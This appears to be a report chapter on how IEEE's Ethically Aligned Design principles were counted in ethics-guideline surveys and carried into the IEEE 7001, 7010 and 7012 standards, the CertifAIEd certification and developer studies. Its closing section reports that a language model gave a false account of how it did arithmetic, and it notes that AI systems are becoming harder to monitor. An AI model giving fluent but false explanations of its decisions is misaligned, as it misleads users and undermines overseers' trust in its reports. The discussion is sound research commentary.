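- Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, searched systematically for guidelines and coded 84 by hand. They found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each. No principle was in all 84.
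- Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents and grouped 47 principles into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency and explainability in 94%.
- Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of them.
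- Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, reviewed 200 documents. Transparency was again the most common principle, at 82.5%, followed by reliability and safety at 78% and fairness at 75.5%.

The first three samples included *Ethically Aligned Design*. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues found fairness in every document, including one with no fairness principle. They had divided the theme into six principles, such as preventing bias and including different groups in design, and counted any document that mentioned at least one. This supports the defence that IEEE covered fairness elsewhere. It also shows that the categories are so broad that a passing mention and a detailed duty can count equally.

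These studies show that most of IEEE's list was mainstream, but they cannot establish that IEEE was the reason.

A rare idea is better evidence that a framework borrowed from IEEE than a common one. Suppose that every framework that borrowed from IEEE would include transparency, and that 87% of the others would too (73 out of 84). If the chance of borrowing seemed to be 50% at first, finding transparency in a new framework would raise it only to about 54%. But if half of borrowers and only 5% of others would include a rare idea, such as a personal data agent, finding that idea would raise the chance from 50% to about 91%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the 87% may itself include some borrowing from IEEE, but the rare idea would still be the stronger evidence.

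Shared sources also make influence hard to trace. IEEE, the AI HLEG and UNESCO all started from international human rights law, and AI4People took four of its five principles from medical ethics. Texts that draw on the same sources will resemble each other even if none of their writers read the others' work.

The documents in a sample are not independent either. A study that counts Version 2, AI4People and the European guidelines as three separate endorsements of transparency is partly counting the same people and sources three times. Effy Vayena co-wrote both AI4People and the 84-document study, so there is also overlap between the people writing the lists and the people counting them.

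## What happened when the principles were put into practice

IEEE's own standards are the easiest place to look for practical effects, because several of them grew out of individual principles. The clearest example is IEEE 7001, which is meant to provide the "measurable, testable levels of transparency" recommended under the transparency principle.

### The transparency standard

IEEE authorised the project, then called P7001, in 2016, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). IEEE therefore developed the principle and the standard at the same time, and the work that the First Edition recommended in 2019 was already well under way. Alan Winfield, the founding chair of the General Principles committee, helped write both. He is named first on the finished standard, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* by Winfield, Watson and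 colleagues (2022), which IEEE approved in December 2021 and published the following March.

In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) defined transparency as honest information about the causes of a decision, given by a system or its designers in a form the recipient can use. The draft standard has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Listing certifiers as a separate audience avoids the First Edition's odd treatment of them as a kind of creator.

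Each level is a yes-or-no test of whether a system demonstrably has some feature. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already had in 2021. Some of the higher levels need techniques that researchers were still developing. These are simplified versions of the levels for robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
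| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative but the users' levels are not, so a manufacturer could provide a simulation instead of a manual.

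Winfield and colleagues graded a fictional robot teddy bear called RoboTED. It has a chatbot that runs over the internet, cameras for eyes, and limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier risk assessment had found that a child might come to believe the bear cared for them, that hackers might break into its systems, and that it kept no log for investigators. For the grading, the researchers assumed the manufacturer had added a log.

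| Audience | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers the risks, and an online visual guide |
| Public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | A safety certificate for electric toys, and a description of how the manufacturer validated the system |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The added log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment |

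RoboTED reaches at least level 1 for every audience, but it may still be impossible to find out why it did something. A level 2 log records what the bear sensed and did, and only at level 4 does the log include reasons. If the bear frightened a child, an investigator could reconstruct what happened but perhaps not why. A system can therefore do reasonably well under the standard and still fall short of the principle that the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable".

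The minimum for compliance is even lower, at level 1 for a single audience, so a robot with a good manual and nothing else would pass. Winfield and colleagues warned that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. They wanted manufacturers to report a level for each audience and to use an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels are high enough.

A company can also use the levels to specify a product before building it. In a second invented example, the manufacturer of a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals chooses level 3 for investigators, and goes no higher because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The chest-scan software learned from past scans, so the same reasoning would favour level 4 for it.

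### Well-being and data agency

The well-being project, P7010, finished first, and IEEE published the result in 2020 as a recommended practice for assessing how a system affects people's lives. *IEEE 7010* (2020) describes it as a voluntary industry standard that can form part of self-governance.

NorwAI's *IEEE standards on AI*, a summary from a Norwegian research centre, lists the assessment's five activities in order. The scan company would start by asking patients and staff which parts of their lives the software might affect. It would then choose indicators, such as anxiety while waiting for a result, and put them on a dashboard. Next it would collect the data, use the results to improve the software, and review the process before starting again. This turns the principle's vague instruction to use the best available metrics into a procedure a company can follow.

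Work on data agency went less smoothly. The project closest to the First Edition's personal data agent was P7006, a proposed standard for an AI agent whose rules and values the individual controls. IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017) authorised the project in March 2017, and the authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2021. No finished standard seems to have followed, and it is unclear whether IEEE formally withdrew the project or let it lapse.

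The P7012 project took eight years to produce a standard. IEEE authorised the project in December 2017, approved the text in November 2025 and published it in January 2026 (IEEE, 2026). The standard, IEEE 7012, lets people offer their own privacy terms to websites, apps and AI agents. A person chooses one or more ready-made agreements from a list kept by a neutral, non-business body, and the service provider accepts one. Both sides keep matching records in case of a dispute.

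IEEE 7012 reverses the usual arrangement, in which the company writes the terms and the customer clicks "accept", but it is more modest than the First Edition's proposal. The personal data agent was supposed to judge requests case by case, whereas 7012 relies on standard contracts and leaves negotiation over their terms out of scope. This is probably also more workable, since a hospital's lawyers could review a list of standard agreements but not a different one for every patient.

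Companies can ignore the standard because it is voluntary. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* describes a follow-up activity called MyTerms, but the standard is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell how many companies will agree to such terms.

IEEE 7012 is listed as active. IEEE retires standards that go ten years without revision, and the other two finished standards are also well within that limit.

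### The certification programme

IEEE also set up a programme to certify products. It began in 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) and is now called CertifAIEd. IEEE certifies individuals too, through training and an exam.

The CertifAIEd programme has four sets of criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The first two match General Principles, and privacy covers part of the data agency principle. Bias has no principle of its own, so its criteria fill a gap in IEEE's list. There are no separate criteria for human rights, well-being, effectiveness, misuse or competence, although the accountability set includes human oversight and "rubber stamping", meaning approval of a machine's output without a real check. A CertifAIEd mark therefore does not show that a product follows all eight principles.

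To get the mark, a company collects evidence for each criterion with the help of an assessor and writes a document called a Case for Ethics. A separate certifier then reviews it, according to IEEE.

The best-documented case is the pilot in Vienna. Wiener Stadtwerke, a city-owned utility group, had built software that sorts customers' emails into about 15 categories. Its energy company received more than 1,000 emails a day, and sorting them took one employee all day. Staff still read every email and wrote the reply.

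Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company who worked on the software, described the assessment in an article for IEEE:

1. The company explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts.
2. The panel considered 26 ethical values, such as dignity and trust, and rated how likely the software was to undermine each one. It judged the overall risk to be low and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria.
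3. IEEE gave the company a list of 43 accountability criteria.
4. The company gathered evidence for all 43, from software documentation to meeting minutes, in a 150-page Case for Ethics.
5. The panel gave feedback on each criterion and confirmed that the case justified certification.

Schabus considered the framework practical and rigorous. The case shows that a company can complete the process, but also that it is laborious. It took 150 pages for a low-risk email sorter that needed only part of one set of criteria. A system for reading chest scans would presumably need much more.

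This case is weak evidence that certification makes products better. The only detailed account is by Schabus, an employee of the certified company, and appears on the website of the organisation that sells the certificate. Schabus wrote that the feedback contained useful pointers for improvement, but did not describe any change to the software. The article also leaves out the 26 values, the 43 criteria and the scores. One reader asked for them in a comment because their organisation was thinking of using the framework.

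Little else about results is public. IEEE's product certification page lists more than 200 authorised assessors but no certified products. IEEE also runs a product registry programme, so there may be more cases than the page suggests. The main CertifAIEd page still quotes the City of Vienna as its example of a satisfied client.

### How the standards compare with the EU's AI Act

The most detailed outside review came from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) compared eight IEEE documents with the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Two experts reviewed each document independently and then agreed on scores from 0 to 1 for the relevant requirements.

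A score is roughly breadth multiplied by depth, so a standard that covered half of a requirement in half of the necessary detail would get about 0.25. The table gives the main scores for six of the documents, with a dash where the reviewers gave none.

| Document | Risk management | Data | Transparency | Record-keeping | Human oversight | Accuracy and robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 (ethical design process) | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.33 | – | – | – |
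| P7001 draft (transparency) | – | – | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.38 | – |
| P7003 draft (bias) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| IEEE 7010 (well-being) | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – |
| ECPAIS accountability | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| ECPAIS transparency | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The draft transparency standard, P7001, scored only 0.22 for transparency because the Act and IEEE use the word differently. The Act's transparency article largely covers the instructions a provider gives users, while P7001 is mostly about explaining a system's behaviour. The draft scored much better on record-keeping, where its detailed levels for accident investigators were useful.

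Soler Garrido and colleagues also doubted that P7001 was as measurable as IEEE had hoped. Some of its tests depended on words like "detailed" and "appropriate", which two assessors could interpret differently. The researchers thought the highest levels might be hard to achieve and noted that the Act did not require them.

Their objection to IEEE 7010 was more fundamental. Its indicators seemed better at detecting trends across a population than at finding the risks of one product. A company could also choose unsuitable indicators and still follow every step, because the standard includes no check on that choice. But the reviewers thought its open-ended questions might reveal harms that a more direct risk assessment would miss.

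The certification criteria had similar problems. About half of the accountability criteria seemed repetitive, abstract, vague or not directly applicable to the Act's requirements, and the scoring looked subjective. By the time the review came out, IEEE had developed a fuller assessment process, which may have helped.

The reviewers were most enthusiastic about the draft standard on bias, which covered a subject where other international standards were lagging.

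Many of the documents were older than the proposed Act, so low scores do not necessarily mean poor work. The reviewers said any substantial match should count as very positive, and they encouraged European standards bodies to draw on IEEE's work.

A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the EU's AI Act that the standard covers. According to a Joint Research Centre brief, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are leading the drafting of these standards. IEEE is not a European standards body, so its standards can get this status only if the European bodies adopt them. None of the standards that came from the General Principles appears to have been adopted this way. IEEE 7000 had the easiest route in 2023, because the international bodies ISO and IEC were already adopting it.

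### Studies of developers

A group of Finnish researchers, including Ville Vakkuri, Kai-Kristian Kemell and Pekka Abrahamsson, studied five companies in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) and found a gap between research on AI ethics and everyday practice. Their later survey of 211 software companies, *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), again found uneven practice. Both studies describe what companies did at the time, but neither can isolate the effect of IEEE's document.

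The same group then developed a method called ECCOLA, described in a 2021 paper. It is a deck of 21 cards with questions for developers to discuss as they work, and it draws largely on *Ethically Aligned Design* and the European guidelines. Karen Rivoire had suggested something similar in the public comments, when she asked IEEE for simple questions. The researchers refined the cards over several years using feedback from users. Such feedback is a sensible way to make a method usable, but it cannot show that the cards make the resulting products more ethical.

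The closest thing to a controlled test of the principles is a study of a different document, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 ethical scenarios to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code. The instruction had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

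The result counts against the idea that publishing good principles is enough to change decisions. It is only weak evidence that IEEE's principles also don't work, because reading a code before answering a questionnaire is very different from spending months building a product to a standard.

No published study seems to have compared systems built with the eight principles to similar systems built without them. Such a study would be difficult, because companies that choose to follow the principles probably differ from other companies in many ways.

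### Whether decisions can always be discoverable

Even if developers follow the transparency principle, a system could be completely open to inspection and still be unintelligible, as Emil Vlad's comment on Version 2 implied.

Winfield and colleagues, who wrote the transparency standard, had the same worry. They asked whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges, and they did not settle the question. Their draft did not specify how to build a "why" function, and they acknowledged that some of the higher levels needed techniques that were not yet ready.

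Whether the principle is achievable depends on what counts as the "basis" of a decision. If the scan company keeps the image, the software version and the settings, it can usually run the software again and inspect every calculation. The basis is discoverable in that sense, but a list of millions of multiplications would not explain the warning to a radiologist.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has made some progress on this second kind of discovery. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps of one of the company's language models. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying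 the one.

This example supports both sides. The researchers did find the basis of a particular decision, as the principle asks, but they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, far short of "always". That figure is for one model and the methods of early 2025, so it is not necessarily a permanent limit.

The example is also a warning that a system with a "why-did-you-do-that" button can give a fluent but false explanation. IEEE 7001 requires the information to be honest, so a false explanation should not count, but an assessor who only checks that the button works could easily miss it. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (2020) suggests measuring whether users know what the system is trying to achieve. That test would detect explanations that people do not understand, but would miss a false one that is convincing.

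Newer systems may make the problem harder. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Vlad's objection therefore still looks right for many current systems, at least if "discoverable" means that a person could understand the reason. A strict reading of "always" would rule out these systems no matter how well they worked, so the Law chapter's more flexible approach to opacity suits them better than the transparency principle.
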